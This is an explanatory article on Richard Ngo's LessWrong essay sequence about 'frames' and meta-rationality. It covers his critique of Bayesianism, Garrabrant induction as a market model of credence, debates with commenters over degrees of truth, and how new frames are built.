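# Richard Ngo on building and switching frames in reasoning about AI risk

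## What is a frame, and what does Ngo claim about frames?

Richard Ngo is a researcher and philosopher who works on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. Alignment is the problem of making such systems pursue what people actually want. At the AI company DeepMind, he was a research engineer on early reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. He was later OpenAI's in-house futurist, on a team that forecast what advanced AI might do and what could go wrong. He has since resigned and works independently.

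Between those two jobs he spent a year on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning. He told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast *Manifold* that this was hardly a field at the time. At DeepMind he had found people more confused than he expected about basic questions, such as what "AGI" means and what the arguments that AI threatens human survival rest on. In July 2023 he began a sequence of essays about what he calls frames, the bundles of concepts, beliefs, habits and values that people think with. He published them on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. The essays are general epistemology (theory of knowledge), and AI comes up only occasionally.

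### Propositions and credences

Ngo contrasts his view with Bayesianism, an older and tidier view in which an ideal reasoner assigns credences to propositions and updates them on evidence by the rules of probability. A proposition is a statement that is, at least in principle, true or false; one of Ngo's examples is "there is a red car in the garage". A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Bayesianism is a large part of formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge with tools from mathematics and logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* (2015) gives the use of probability theory to explain scientific reasoning as its first example of such work.

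Take the car. Suppose a woman comes home and thinks it an even bet, 0.5, that the car is in the garage. Then she notices the keys on their hook. When the car is in, the keys hang there nine times out of ten. When the car is out they hang there only two times out of ten, because now and then somebody drives off with the spare set. Bayes's rule combines these numbers:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

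So her credence should go from 50% to about 82%.

Ngo accepts this calculation, which works because everyone in the house agrees on what a car is, what it takes to be in a garage and why keys are evidence. He is interested in what happens when people lack that sort of agreement. In *Meta-rationality and frames*, the essay that opens the sequence, he describes the familiar experience of holding a strong belief but being unable to persuade anyone else of it, because it came from a whole background perspective rather than a single argument or piece of evidence. The person built up that perspective from a great many observations and cannot simply pass it on. Ngo thinks a theory that assigns credences to isolated propositions explains too little about that background.

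### The definition

Ngo defines a frame, "very roughly", as a cluster of mental entities and processes that "tend to be active in conjunction with each other". The entities can be concepts, beliefs, heuristics, instincts, habits, skills, mental models, desires or values. His examples include ideologies such as environmentalism, communism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now), and scientific paradigms such as Darwinism, quantum physics and deep learning (the approach to AI based on large neural networks). He also counts life philosophies like stoicism and careerism, moral drives like patriotism and compassion, epistemologies like empiricism, lasting personality traits like ambition and narcissism, and broad rules of thumb like "follow common-sense advice" or "move as fast as possible".

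Whether something is a frame is a matter of degree, and frames exist at several levels at once. Ngo illustrates this with the voltage across a component in an electrical circuit. People who think about voltage tend to think about current and resistance too, so the three concepts form a small cluster. That cluster is part of knowing how to design circuits, which is part of electrical engineering. An even higher-level frame is the idea that one can understand the world mechanistically and scientifically. Each level is a frame, and which one to talk about depends on the purpose. Ngo mostly talks about high-level frames, which people apply across different subjects. For the low-level frames that small children learn, he refers readers to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*.

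Ngo admits that his definition, which covers both narcissism and quantum physics, is loose. He names two ways to tighten it. One would build on Garrabrant induction, a formal method that sets credences as prices in a market where algorithms trade. The other would borrow from predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience on which the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. He adopts neither, because he doubts that either would capture the practical side of what he means, and says he would rather be "approximately right than precisely wrong". In *Frames in context*, the second essay, he also concedes that the broader the notion of a frame, the harder it is to draw predictions or practical advice from the theory. He presents that essay as an argument that there may be a gap to fill, and leaves it to later essays to show that frames fill it.

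Ngo's reasons for choosing the word "frame" help clarify what he means by it. He wanted a word that, like "worldview" and "ideology", links claims about how the world is to claims about what people ought to do. But he considered those two words too broad, since most people subscribe to at most a handful of ideologies. (He had used "worldview" himself in 2022, when he wrote about how to act when worldviews conflict.) He rejected "lens" because a lens only helps a person interpret what is in front of them, whereas a frame also includes skills, desires and ways of acting. His second choice was "memeplex", which means a group of ideas that spread together. He also liked that "frame" is a standard term in some kinds of therapy, where people talk of "holding a frame", and that it recalls the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI and philosophy about how to work out which facts an action changes and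 which it leaves alone. Writers on LessWrong had already used "frame" to mean a way of presenting something, a way of seeing it and a framework for thinking about it.

### A mind as a collection of frames

Ngo's central claim in the sequence is that people should think about thinking mainly in terms of frames and how they interact. He sees the mind as a collection of many frames, which a person usually applies in different contexts, and holds that consistency within a frame is a much higher priority than consistency between frames. On this view, the classic skills of rationality, such as assigning credences or comparing the costs and benefits of two plans, apply mostly within each frame.

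He supports this with cases in which capable people are inconsistent. Some leading scientists, though very good at building a coherent understanding of a hard subject, keep religious beliefs that contradict their science, and cope by treating the two as separate domains. People who accept utilitarianism intellectually, and so think they should help wherever help does the most good, still feel a visceral pull to help whoever is nearby, however "inefficient" that is. Most people behave quite differently in different company. Writers on rationality have often taken such observations as proof that humans are less rational than they think. Ngo instead asks why consistency across distant subjects is so difficult and feels so unnatural, and answers that minds are divided into frames.

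Ngo calls these cases appeals to intuition and leaves the detailed arguments to later essays. Inconsistency alone would be explained just as well if a person had a single set of beliefs, too large to check, with errors scattered throughout. If Ngo is right, contradictions should be more common between contexts than within any one of them, which would favour frames over this explanation. The scientist and the utilitarian fit that pattern, but he picked them as illustrations, and neither essay offers even a rough count of contradictions.

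The picture also explains the name of the sequence. Meta-rationality is the skill of dealing well with several, possibly contradictory, frames when a person's cognitive limits prevent them from fully merging those frames. Ngo claims that people often can't merge their frames and need some way to carry on regardless. He does not claim that contradictory frames are all equally good, or that merging them would be a mistake for someone who could do it.

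His main example is how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy divides its money among several worldviews, including one focused on animal welfare, one on climate change and one on AI risk (the opening essay's only mention of AI risk). Its staff can compare grants within a worldview directly by expected utility, the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability. This method doesn't work across worldviews because their values differ so much, so Open Philanthropy gives each worldview its own budget.

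Without separate budgets for each worldview, a donor's decision can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.1 in the AI-risk worldview and 0.9 in the animal-welfare one. A grant on AI risk scores 1,000,000 points on the first worldview's scale, with one point for each future person it might protect, and a grant for hens scores 100 on the second's. Weighted by credence, the scores are 100,000 and 90, so all the money goes to AI risk. But if one point on the first scale stood for a million future people instead of one, the AI-risk grant would score 1, or 0.1 after weighting, and all the money would go to hens. Neither worldview determines the exchange rate between the two scales, and separate budgets let the donor act without one.

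But somebody still has to decide how large each budget should be, and a committed Bayesian could fairly reply that this decision amounts to setting an exchange rate. Ngo's essay gives no rule for sizing the budgets. The example shows that an organisation can act sensibly on several frames without merging them, but it is weaker evidence that credences play no part in choosing between them.

### Where the ideas come from

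The term "meta-rationality" comes from David Chapman, whose book *In the Cells of the Eggplant* explores this style of thinking. Ngo says he draws many of his key ideas from the book. Its title comes from a joke in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told yes, looks, finds none, and learns that the water is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is correct to a chemist but useless to someone who is thirsty. More evidence about the refrigerator wouldn't settle whether it was a good answer, because the two people are using "water" for different purposes. Ngo reports that Chapman is broadly happy with his version of meta-rationality, although they disagree on some points.

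Like Chapman, Ngo is reacting against schools of epistemology that centre on explicit reasoning, and often on formal models of it. He singles out Bayesianism as Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it, which Ngo calls "bayesian rationalism" and which has greatly influenced LessWrong. He also singles out critical rationalism, the view of Karl Popper and later David Deutsch that evidence can refute a theory but never gives a reason to accept it. He thinks both improved greatly on what came before, and says that is why their mistakes are worth correcting.

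Ngo takes much of the case against these schools from Thomas Kuhn, Paul Feyerabend and other philosophers of science. Kuhn said that scientists mostly work inside a paradigm, a shared set of basic concepts and methods that they do not test claim by claim. Ngo's concept of a frame extends that idea well beyond science. Feyerabend went further than Kuhn and argued that there are no rules for how science should progress. In a footnote to *Frames in context*, Ngo agrees that "anything goes" while someone is constructing a frame, which is often haphazard, but he holds that there are still constraints on what a frame is for and on how to judge it once it exists.

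Ngo also draws on the work of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who have tried to adapt the Bayesian approach to reasoners with limited computing power. This work includes Garrabrant induction and the study of embedded agency, which deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about. A reasoner with limited computing power might need separate frames because, unlike an ideal Bayesian, it doesn't have time to consider everything together. Ngo draws on machine learning and neuroscience too, and intends his account to cover human cognition and potentially artificial cognition.

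### What he set out to do, and what he published

Ngo stated his purpose most plainly in the comments under *Frames in context*. A reader had urged him to start from the existing mathematics of predictive coding. Ngo replied that he might do so if this were his main research priority, but that he wanted a "minimum viable epistemology" that would refute bayesian rationalism and help "rationalists reason better about AI". By rationalists he means, roughly, the community around LessWrong.

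Neither essay works through an argument about AI to show how that help would go. Ngo came closer in what he told Hsu, though he did not use the word "frame". He said that machine learning researchers used to regard any talk of AGI as ungrounded, which he put down partly to territoriality. But he also thought that people who talk about AGI are trying to develop almost a different ontology, a different set of basic concepts, which is very hard to connect to established ones like statistical learning theory. If that is right, more evidence alone would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides had no common terms for stating what the evidence was about.

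Ngo planned to follow the sequence's introduction with six essays, covering frames in context, operating frames, acquiring and improving them, constructing new ones, evaluating their predictions, and evaluating their decisions. He meant to add six more on complex interactions between frames. On the sequence's page, *Meta-rationality*, he promised the first half within a month and the second in the month or two after that. He published the introduction and the first of the six essays on 3 July 2023, and the sequence then stopped for more than two years.

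In 2026, Ngo published a third essay, which he had written in 2023 but not uploaded, after a comment from another LessWrong user prompted him to go back and fill in the gaps. It covers how frames are structured, how people learn them and how they build new ones, topics he had planned to spread over several essays. In a note at the top, Ngo wrote that he still broadly stood by the ideas, though not necessarily by every specific claim, and that in his recent thinking on the subject he tries to be much more precise and no longer uses the word "frame" much.

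## How does a frame differ from a hypothesis, and can frames be compared?

In the comments under *Frames in context*, a reader asked Ngo how a frame differs from a hypothesis. If there is no difference, the reader pointed out, a Bayesian can assign each frame a probability and average their predictions as usual, without needing meta-rationality. Suppose a carbon tax has a 90% chance of cutting emissions under one frame and a 40% chance under another. A Bayesian who thinks the first frame is 70% likely to be right and the second 30% would estimate the chance as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

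Ngo replied that frames, unlike Bayesian hypotheses, don't exclude one another. His physics frame and his biology frame could both be mostly true and still conflict in the few places where they overlap. He tentatively gave the example of weight loss, where the physics frame supports "calories in = calories out", which may be a bad model of most actual diets. If both frames can be mostly true at once, it makes no sense to split 100% probability between them.

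This reply is weaker than it looks, because overlapping events can still have probabilities. Rain and wind can both happen tomorrow, and a forecaster can give each a 60% chance by keeping track of the four combinations. But this works only because each combination either happens or doesn't, whereas the physics frame is *mostly* right. Ngo seems to have moved towards this view. In a 2026 comment, he explained that he had meant to write that overlapping theories can't have credences that sum to one, but was no longer sure of it. He now thought the deeper difficulty was that theories are only ever approximately correct.

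### Truth by degrees

Ngo thinks it is futile to call Darwin's theory of evolution, as Darwin left it, true or false as a whole. Parts of it were false and parts were too vague to evaluate, yet it was far better than any other theory of its subject. Ngo thinks the same about everyday mental models, such as a person's idea of how a bicycle works. He doesn't expect progress to fix this, except perhaps in physics, mathematics and theoretical computer science. Anyone who describes the large-scale features of the world has to simplify, and so has to trade accuracy against usefulness. Newton's mechanics is less true than Einstein's, but people still use it because, unlike Aristotle's physics, it is close enough.

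A Bayesian can partly account for theories that are only approximately true. Ngo allows that someone might have high credence that current evolutionary theory is fairly close to the truth, and low credence that it is entirely true or that it is mostly false. But it is hard to define "close", especially when two models answer different questions.

Ngo asks readers to imagine an economist and an environmentalist debating climate change. The economist is much better at predicting the specific consequences of many policies. The environmentalist makes a few big predictions, such as that the proposed measures won't keep atmospheric carbon dioxide below 450 parts per million, and considers most of the economist's forecasts irrelevant. Judging whose model is truer by counting correct predictions would favour whoever makes more of them, and using the percentage correct would favour whoever sticks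 to safe ones.

Critical rationalists would not score the two at all, because they think evidence can only refute a theory. Ngo finds it very counterintuitive that a record of good predictions should give no reason to believe a theory. He also thinks the approach works better in science, where a new theory often permanently replaces an old one, than in a debate like this one. The economist and the environmentalist probably each have some good points and some big mistakes, so a sensible listener wants to draw on both views.

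Frames also differ from both hypotheses and models because they can include moral claims. A typical model only describes how the world works, whereas in a frame like environmentalism or a religion, the factual and moral claims depend on each other. In Ngo's simplest example, people who stop believing in a god usually drop the moral claims specific to that god's religion.

Ngo contrasts frames with model-based reinforcement learning, a way of building AI systems that learn by trial and error. Such a system typically has one module that predicts the result of an action and another that rates that result. He doesn't think a frame can be divided this way, because its predictions and values use the same basic concepts, so it is hard to change one without the other. Frames also jointly guide one person, unlike a group of separate agents that each act on the world for themselves.

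### A market in predictions

Ngo's best model of how frames gain trust starts from Garrabrant induction, which treats credences as market prices. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues devised it for a reasoner who hasn't yet worked out which mathematical statements are true. According to LessWrong's *Logical Induction*, beliefs are good on this theory if it is computationally difficult to win bets against them.

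Roughly, the market has a share for each mathematical statement, which pays 1 if a proof of the statement eventually turns up. The share's price, between 0 and 1, is the system's current credence in the statement. The traders are all the algorithms that run in polynomial time (loosely, those whose running time doesn't explode as the problem grows). They enter one after another, each with some starting wealth, and their trades move the prices. When a proof arrives, the shares pay out, and the traders who did well have more money to move the next day's prices. The credences needn't obey the rules of probability on any given day, but they come to obey them in the limit.

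A much simplified version of the algorithm shows why this helps with the economist and the environmentalist. In this version, prices stay fixed while people bet, and every stake is one unit. At a price of 0.9, one unit buys 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11 shares, which pay 1.11 if the event happens, a gain of about 0.11. At a price of 0.2, one unit buys 5 shares, for a gain of 4 if the event happens. One win at 0.2 therefore earns as much as 36 wins at 0.9. An economist who wins twenty safe bets at 0.9 gains about 2.2 units, while an environmentalist gains 4 by winning a single bet at 0.2 that almost nobody else would take.

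The environmentalist's gain could have been luck. If 0.2 was the right price, the environmentalist had a 20% chance of gaining 4 and an 80% chance of losing 1, for an average gain of zero. Wealth separates insight from luck only over many bets, and someone whose frame makes a few big predictions about the coming century won't place many. But the market does solve the problem that different frames address different questions. Traders don't have to bet on everything, and they can't get rich by predicting what the market already expects. The drawback is that a trader's wealth depends on who else is in the market. Ngo concedes that this may seem weird, but thinks it is unavoidable if there is no way to compare models directly.

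Garrabrant traders deal only in beliefs, so in 2023 Ngo proposed adding a decision market and some kind of voting system. The decision market came from Rational Inductive Agents, a variant in which traders compete over what to do by bidding. Frames would earn wealth from both their predictions and their influence on decisions, then spend it to determine which values the decisions should serve.

The proposal gives good forecasters a say over values, which is harder to accept than the rest of it. If a religion's moral claims depend on its factual ones, it seems fair for it to lose votes when its predictions fail. But being good at forecasting fuel prices does not obviously qualify the economist to decide how much people should care about coral reefs. Ngo called the proposal his "current best guess" and left the details for an unpublished essay in the sequence.

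### Two readers who thought the idea was not new

The reader who urged Ngo to start from the mathematics of predictive coding went through the contrasts in *Frames in context* one by one and found that the theory already covered nearly all of them. Predictive coding describes a stack of models in which the higher ones predict the output of the lower ones, and the errors pass back up. The reader thought frames were just these "hierarchical generative models", which overlap, vary in accuracy, and drive action as well as belief. They also shape what counts as an observation. Someone whose high-level model includes "Soviet communism is good" will see a man arrested by the KGB as a likely traitor, while someone with the opposite model would also predict the arrest but see a dissident.

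Ngo liked the comparison but resisted the idea that a plan is just a prediction about one's own actions. A creature that wanted only to predict well could sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. The reader answered that evolution has fixed certain predictions, such as "I will not be hungry", and that people act to make them come true. Ngo then imagined being stranded in a desert with no food. If he really believed that he wouldn't be hungry in ten hours, he could infer that rescue was coming. He couldn't infer that, so the fixed prediction was behaving like a goal, and he saw no reason to call it a belief. This seems right about deliberate planning, but the reader had already said that the theory applied more directly to low-level machinery than to people making explicit plans, so they mostly disagreed about which level to describe. In his 2026 essay, Ngo said it was plausible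 that frames should be formalised as hierarchical generative models, and that he had mainly lacked the time to do it.

Another reader thought Ngo was describing uncertainty about "binding", meaning where a model applies and which things in the world its terms refer to. For example, the flat-Earth model makes good predictions over a few miles and the spherical one over a much wider range, while the economist's and environmentalist's models apply to different situations. On this account, we can keep ordinary Bayesian models and add some uncertainty about when to use them. Ngo objected that binding sounded all-or-nothing. He thinks nearly all cats are *kinda* carnivorous, since they prefer meat and would probably get ill without it, but might survive. His uncertainty about whether cats are carnivorous is therefore not about which cats the word applies to. The binding account works well for models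 that apply to different situations, but explains less about a theory like Darwin's, which is partly wrong even about the things it is meant to describe.

### "Why I'm not a Bayesian"

Neither of the 2023 essays got much attention on LessWrong. In November 2025 the opening essay had 64 points (a weighted tally of readers' votes) and 2 comments, and *Frames in context* had 39 points and 9 comments. Ngo's *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), which makes much of the same case about models instead of frames, had 218 points and 104 comments by about autumn 2025. Its top comment, which was critical, had 153 points, more than the two earlier essays combined.

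In this essay Ngo breaks Bayesianism into five claims and attacks the most basic, that ideal reasoning deals in propositions that are either true or false. If he says there is a grocery store 500 metres from his house, for example, that is probably roughly true but not exactly true. Ordinary deduction also doesn't preserve degrees of truth. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and "every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre" is exactly true, but together they imply that there are no mountains. Ngo proposes making exact claims about the model (in the spherical model, all surface points are equally far from the centre) and reserving degrees of truth for how well the model as a whole fits the world.

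Ngo admits that he can't define those degrees, and Karl Popper tried to define them and failed. Machine learning researchers score a model by its loss, a measure of its errors, but the loss depends heavily on the test data. Ngo keeps Bayesianism for the special case in which people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true.

John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency, wrote the top comment. He agreed that people should think in large models and that the problems were real, but thought degrees of truth did not help solve them. He argued that the error in "500 metres" is measured in metres, not in degrees of falsehood. Words like "large" have several meanings, and in his view the interesting question is how listeners use context to pick the right one. He added that a Bayesian can treat fuzzy categories as clusters of similar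 things and estimate how likely an object is to belong to each.

Ngo answered with the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. The friend has never considered whether humanity would count as extinct if people had genetically engineered themselves into a new species or uploaded their minds to computers, so in Ngo's view there is no fact about what the friend meant. Wentworth replied that a Bayesian can treat the meaning as a hidden variable and stay uncertain about it even after learning every physical fact. He compared it to the temperature in a simple model of a gas, where knowing the speed of every particle still leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature. Ngo asked what would resolve the remaining uncertainty, and Wentworth said that nothing would.

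The gas example shows that a quantity no observation could settle may still be useful in a model. It is less clear how the number would help the friend. If two people bet on extinction, and in a century everyone has uploaded, they can't use a 60% probability that "extinct" included uploading to decide who should pay.

Mark Xu, another commenter, came closer to a definition by suggesting that a model's degree of truth might be the amount of noise one has to add to its predictions to make them fit best. Newton's mechanics needs very little noise for a thrown ball and more for objects near the speed of light. This expresses "kinda true" in Bayesian terms, and it works well when two models predict the same quantities. The economist and the environmentalist predict different quantities, so it doesn't make their frames any easier to compare.

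Abram Demski partly supported Ngo with an argument from logic. "This sentence is false" can be neither true nor false. But if a sentence's truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the truth of its denial is 1 minus that number, then the truth v of "this sentence is false" must satisfy v = 1 − v, so v = ½. Adding only the value ½ to true and false isn't enough, because "this sentence is either false or ½" can't consistently take any of those three values. The logician Jan Łukasiewicz used the whole range from 0 to 1. Demski concluded that degrees of truth are useful in any language in which people can discuss the truth of their own statements. Wentworth accepted the point about self-reference but expected the result to look basically Bayesian for Ngo's purposes, and Demski agreed.

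Demski also doubted that models are an alternative to propositions, since one can write any formal model as a list of propositions. Ngo replied that he was happy to use propositions about models, but objected to using propositions about complicated parts of reality. There, he said, the natural claim is "this is well modelled by X", which is almost never wholly true or false. He noticed some tension in this, because people can infer claims about the world from a good model. Demski was no longer sure where they disagreed, but still thought the essay overstated its case.

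Ngo draws one conclusion about AI, that nobody should be very confident about complex domains, such as superintelligence, of which nobody has a sophisticated model. Raymond Douglas, who was mostly persuaded by what Ngo says about models, replied that this might be true but didn't obviously follow from the argument. A theory being only roughly true is no reason to doubt its main prediction. Newton's theory, for example, is only roughly true but predicts eclipses well. Ngo's conclusion therefore also depends on current theories of superintelligence being poor, and he would have to examine them to show that.

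### Why wealth is not truth

Ngo has changed his opinion of Garrabrant induction several times. In his 2020 essay *Against strong bayesianism*, he argued that an ideal Bayesian simulates every possible universe rather than thinking in any ordinary sense, and a footnote extended the criticism, less confidently, to Garrabrant's method. In 2023 he based his own proposal on the method. In 2024 he criticised it in passing for assigning credences to propositions, although he also suggested that traders' money might measure degrees of truth. In a 2026 follow-up essay he withdrew that criticism as "pretty off-base". The method does assign credences to propositions, but in the process it also assigns wealth to traders, which is something like assigning degrees of truth to models. He now calls it a major step towards a formal account of how science works, which he considers a far better guide than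 Bayesianism to hard problems like AI alignment.

One of the four remaining gaps he lists concerns old evidence. A trader earns nothing for explaining what everyone already knows. Scientists give a new theory some credit for that, but less than for a successful prediction, because its author may have built it to fit. Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that considers every computer program as a hypothesis, needs no such discount. It halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit of length, so building known facts into a theory already lowers its probability. Scientists can't do the same, because they can't measure the length of a theory that is partly in their heads. One commenter proposed keeping Solomonoff induction as the ideal and explaining the discount by how imprecisely scientists measure complexity.

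Traders also aren't quite models. Suppose "A" sells for 0.6 and "A or B" for 0.5. A trader can sell the first, buy the second and make at least 0.1 whatever happens, since "A or B" pays whenever "A" does. It gets richer without any opinion about A or B. Ngo expects traders with real insight to win the most in the long run, but he would like a proof. Traders also differ from theories in that scientists can drop one wrong belief from a theory and the theory keeps most of its reputation, while a new trader starts afresh. Ngo suggests that traders might donate to or invest in each other, but he isn't sure whether this adds anything important.

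The last gap is the most damaging to the idea that wealth measures truth, because theories have to share money but don't have to share truth. Suppose a theory with 8 units divides them equally among four versions of itself, which differ only in the tenth decimal place of some constant. Each version now has 2 units, though it is just as true as the original was, and a mediocre rival with 3 units is richer than any of them. Contrarians do too well for a related reason. The largest profits come from betting against the consensus, so a contrarian can end up richer than a conformist who is right more often. Grouping similar traders and adding up their wealth only moves the problem up a level, as Ngo says, because the groups still compete for the same money.

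Ngo suggests asking what the measure is for. If the aim is to decide which model gets the most influence over an action, models must compete, and something like wealth is appropriate. But people also have to decide how far to trust any model at all, rather than intuition, habit or tradition. They do better to stick with what has worked before when even the best theory of a subject is bad, but they can follow a very good theory to strange conclusions. One model's truth, in this sense, does not reduce another's.

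A commenter on the 2026 essay raised a more technical problem. In the published algorithm, each trader has a budget that limits how much it can lose, but the designer can divide the budget among traders almost freely without losing the guarantees. The algorithm also runs every trader every day, however badly it has done. So the wealth that successful theories build up and failed ones lose in Ngo's story matters little in the mathematics he borrows it from. The commenter thought the story fitted bounded rational inductive agents much better, because their decision auction excludes hypotheses that have run out of money. In 2023, Ngo had wanted to combine similar decision-making agents with Garrabrant's.

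## How are new frames built, and why would progress depend on them?

A Garrabrant inductor finds good traders by trying every algorithm in turn. Ngo points out that this gives no insight into how to come up with a good trader, and people don't have time to try everything. In his third essay, he says that people learn nearly all their frames from others, but that progress depends on somebody building new ones.

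### What a frame picks out

In any situation, a person knows far more than they can use and has to work out which parts matter. Ngo thinks people do much of this through frames, often by a sudden shift in perception rather than explicit reasoning. His example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The same two long shapes are the duck's bill or the rabbit's ears. Once someone sees a duck, they can find the eye and the bill and interpret everything else to fit, although the lines haven't changed.

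People with different frames can also share a concept but notice different things about it. A builder and an economist looking at a house both know what a window is, but the builder may notice that the sill is rotting, while the economist notices that the view adds to the price. Ngo suspects that few or no specific claims about electricity matter to all of a quantum physicist, an engineer, a biologist and a meteorologist, even though in some sense they are all thinking about the same thing.

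### Learning a frame and stepping outside it

Ngo thinks people pick up almost all their frames, apart from those they form in early infancy, by watching others, listening and reading. He compares this to the training of large neural networks, which also learn mostly from what people have already produced. People build each frame gradually out of simpler ones, so someone who knows a lot of history will find it easier to learn a new way of thinking about modern society.

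A new frame often seems confused or nonsensical at first, because it uses familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways. An economist who calls a well-built four-bedroom house "too small" sounds silly to a builder, until he realises she means too small for such an expensive plot. To learn her frame, he has to step outside his own for long enough to understand hers on its own terms. People often feel a strong urge to defend their existing frame instead.

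Ngo considers this ability the core of "scout mindset", Julia Galef's term for wanting to see what is true rather than defend a side. But he thinks the term covers two different activities. One is filling in a missing fact, such as what the house would sell for, and the other is stepping back from a whole frame. So when he wants to be precise, he talks about a "multiple frames mindset", which means trying to keep track of at least two frames throughout a disagreement. He offers no evidence that people who do this reach better conclusions, and someone could follow two frames faithfully and still trust the wrong one. Keeping track of both should at least help people notice when they are arguing about what "too small" means rather than about the house.

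Many frames are compatible. For the others, people need rules about when to use each one, which requires sharpening the boundaries between them. Chapman calls things without exact boundaries "nebulous", after clouds, which meteorologists can describe usefully even though nobody can say exactly where a cloud begins. According to Ngo, passive learning is seldom enough to make a frame less nebulous. People have to direct their attention to whatever the frame leaves uncertain, or to cases near its edge. Scientists do this when they run experiments and solve puzzles within an agreed paradigm, which Kuhn called normal science. This work makes a frame more consistent, and only then can people assign coherent credences to the claims of some frames.

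Ngo also warns against defining categories too exactly. He blames a large share of the mistakes in academic philosophy on the desire to draw exact boundaries around fuzzy categories, and treats questions like "is X really Y?" as a warning sign. The most useful categories are often fuzzy, and an exact definition that suits one frame may not suit another.

### Merging frames and reinterpreting them

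Two well-developed frames that seem to contradict each other are sometimes each right in different cases. Ngo calls finding those cases "case-based merging". For example, some people habitually judge an argument in isolation, while others insist on considering who is making it and why. Ngo recommends the first approach in philosophy debates and the second in policy debates. He expects such solutions to be common because there are so many ways to vary a strategy that few conflicts are unavoidable. Working out when to use each frame can be difficult, but he thinks realising that they aren't inherently opposed is often a large part of the work.

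This works less well for frames that claim to cover everything. Ngo asks whether to be a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, or a consequentialist, who thinks only results matter. He answers "yes and yes". But a consequentialist who ignores results in half of cases has given up consequentialism. His proposal to use Bayesian methods within a frame and meta-rationality between frames has the same problem, since a committed Bayesian thinks the rules of probability apply everywhere.

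Ngo thinks the most important progress comes from a deeper kind of ontological shift, in which people reinterpret the basic concepts of existing frames. People once classified animals by their physical features. Biologists still study those features, but now mainly as evidence of where a species belongs on the evolutionary tree. A whale's fins no longer make it a fish, because its other features show that its ancestors were land mammals. An older ontology often remains useful, as Newton's mechanics does.

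Ngo says he wishes he had a recipe for coming up with such a shift. He follows Kuhn's account, in which normal science turns up anomalies that the paradigm can't explain. Mercury's orbit, for instance, drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. When the anomalies become too pressing to ignore, scientists enter a crisis, question their assumptions and produce an alternative, which they then develop until it wins general acceptance. Ngo calls producing the alternative "the key mysterious step". New frames often have gaping holes that make them look absurd, so persisting with one can be more like a leap of faith than a carefully weighed decision.

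Ngo's best suggestion about the mysterious step of inventing a frame comes from the linguist George Lakoff, who argued that metaphor runs through even our most basic concepts. People may start by noticing an abstract similarity to a frame they already have. For example, early students of electricity thought of it as a fluid, and people still talk about current. This explains where some new frames come from, but not how to tell a promising metaphor from a bad one. Ngo relies for that on what the philosopher Michael Strevens calls the iron rule of science, which requires scientists to settle their disagreements by empirical tests.

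### Do scientists search for theories?

Ngo thinks Bayesianism leaves out the mysterious step of creating hypotheses. It treats them as if they already existed, so that a reasoner only has to search for the one that best fits the evidence. But he says poets and architects create their poems and buildings rather than searching for them. A designer constructs an answer gradually and has something complete only at the end. Because a new ontology goes beyond the old one in ways that people can't yet imagine, defining the space to search would be most of the work of inventing it.

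Ngo's main target is a calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so 10 bits can single out one hypothesis among 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky considers a case with 100 million hypotheses, where it takes about 27 bits to make the right one more likely than not. A test that provides only 20 bits would let through about one wrong hypothesis in a million, leaving around a hundred candidates. He argues that the same arithmetic applies to hunches, so a brain with fewer than 10 bits of relevant evidence can't single out a correct 10-bit hypothesis, consciously or otherwise.

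Yudkowsky uses this to defend Einstein's confidence in general relativity. When asked what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted the theory, Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to pick out the right equations from a vast number of others, or he would not have thought of them at all. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough evidence to find the equations but too little to be confident in them.

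Ngo calls the 10-bit claim "technically correct but laughably irrelevant". Everyone who ever formulated a scientific hypothesis has had trillions of photons enter their eyes, which he reckons gave them billions of times more evidence than they needed. So a shortage of bits can't explain why some of their hypotheses were wrong. He compares the claim to explaining how people climb stairs by citing the energy stored in their mass according to relativity.

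The photons are a poor example because most carry almost no information about gravity, and Yudkowsky was talking about evidence that bears on the hypothesis. The drift in Mercury's orbit supports Ngo's point better. Astronomers had known about it since 1859, so any physicist could have looked it up in 1910, but only Einstein went on to produce general relativity. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that, because human brains are inefficient, Einstein probably had overwhelmingly more evidence than a perfect reasoner would have needed. If so, other physicists were not held back by having less evidence than the theoretical minimum.

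Ngo has also argued that if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one bit of usable evidence about how to unify quantum physics with general relativity, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. A commenter replied that string theory already offers many consistent ways to unify the two. If that is right, the example counts against Ngo, because physicists have built candidate theories but lack the evidence to choose between them.

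A Bayesian could accept all this and still keep the ideal search as a standard. Engineers have long used the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines to rule out designs, even though it doesn't tell them how to build an engine. Yudkowsky's limit similarly implies that someone who describes in detail the animals on a planet nobody has observed is almost certainly wrong, however inspired they feel. But the standard is hard to apply. *Science Isn't Strict Enough* compares Bayesian reasoning without overwhelming evidence to mathematics, where one error in a hundred steps can lead to any conclusion, and says that science has good reason to demand experiments instead. The ideal may help scientists judge a theory they already have, but it gives them very little help in developing a new one.

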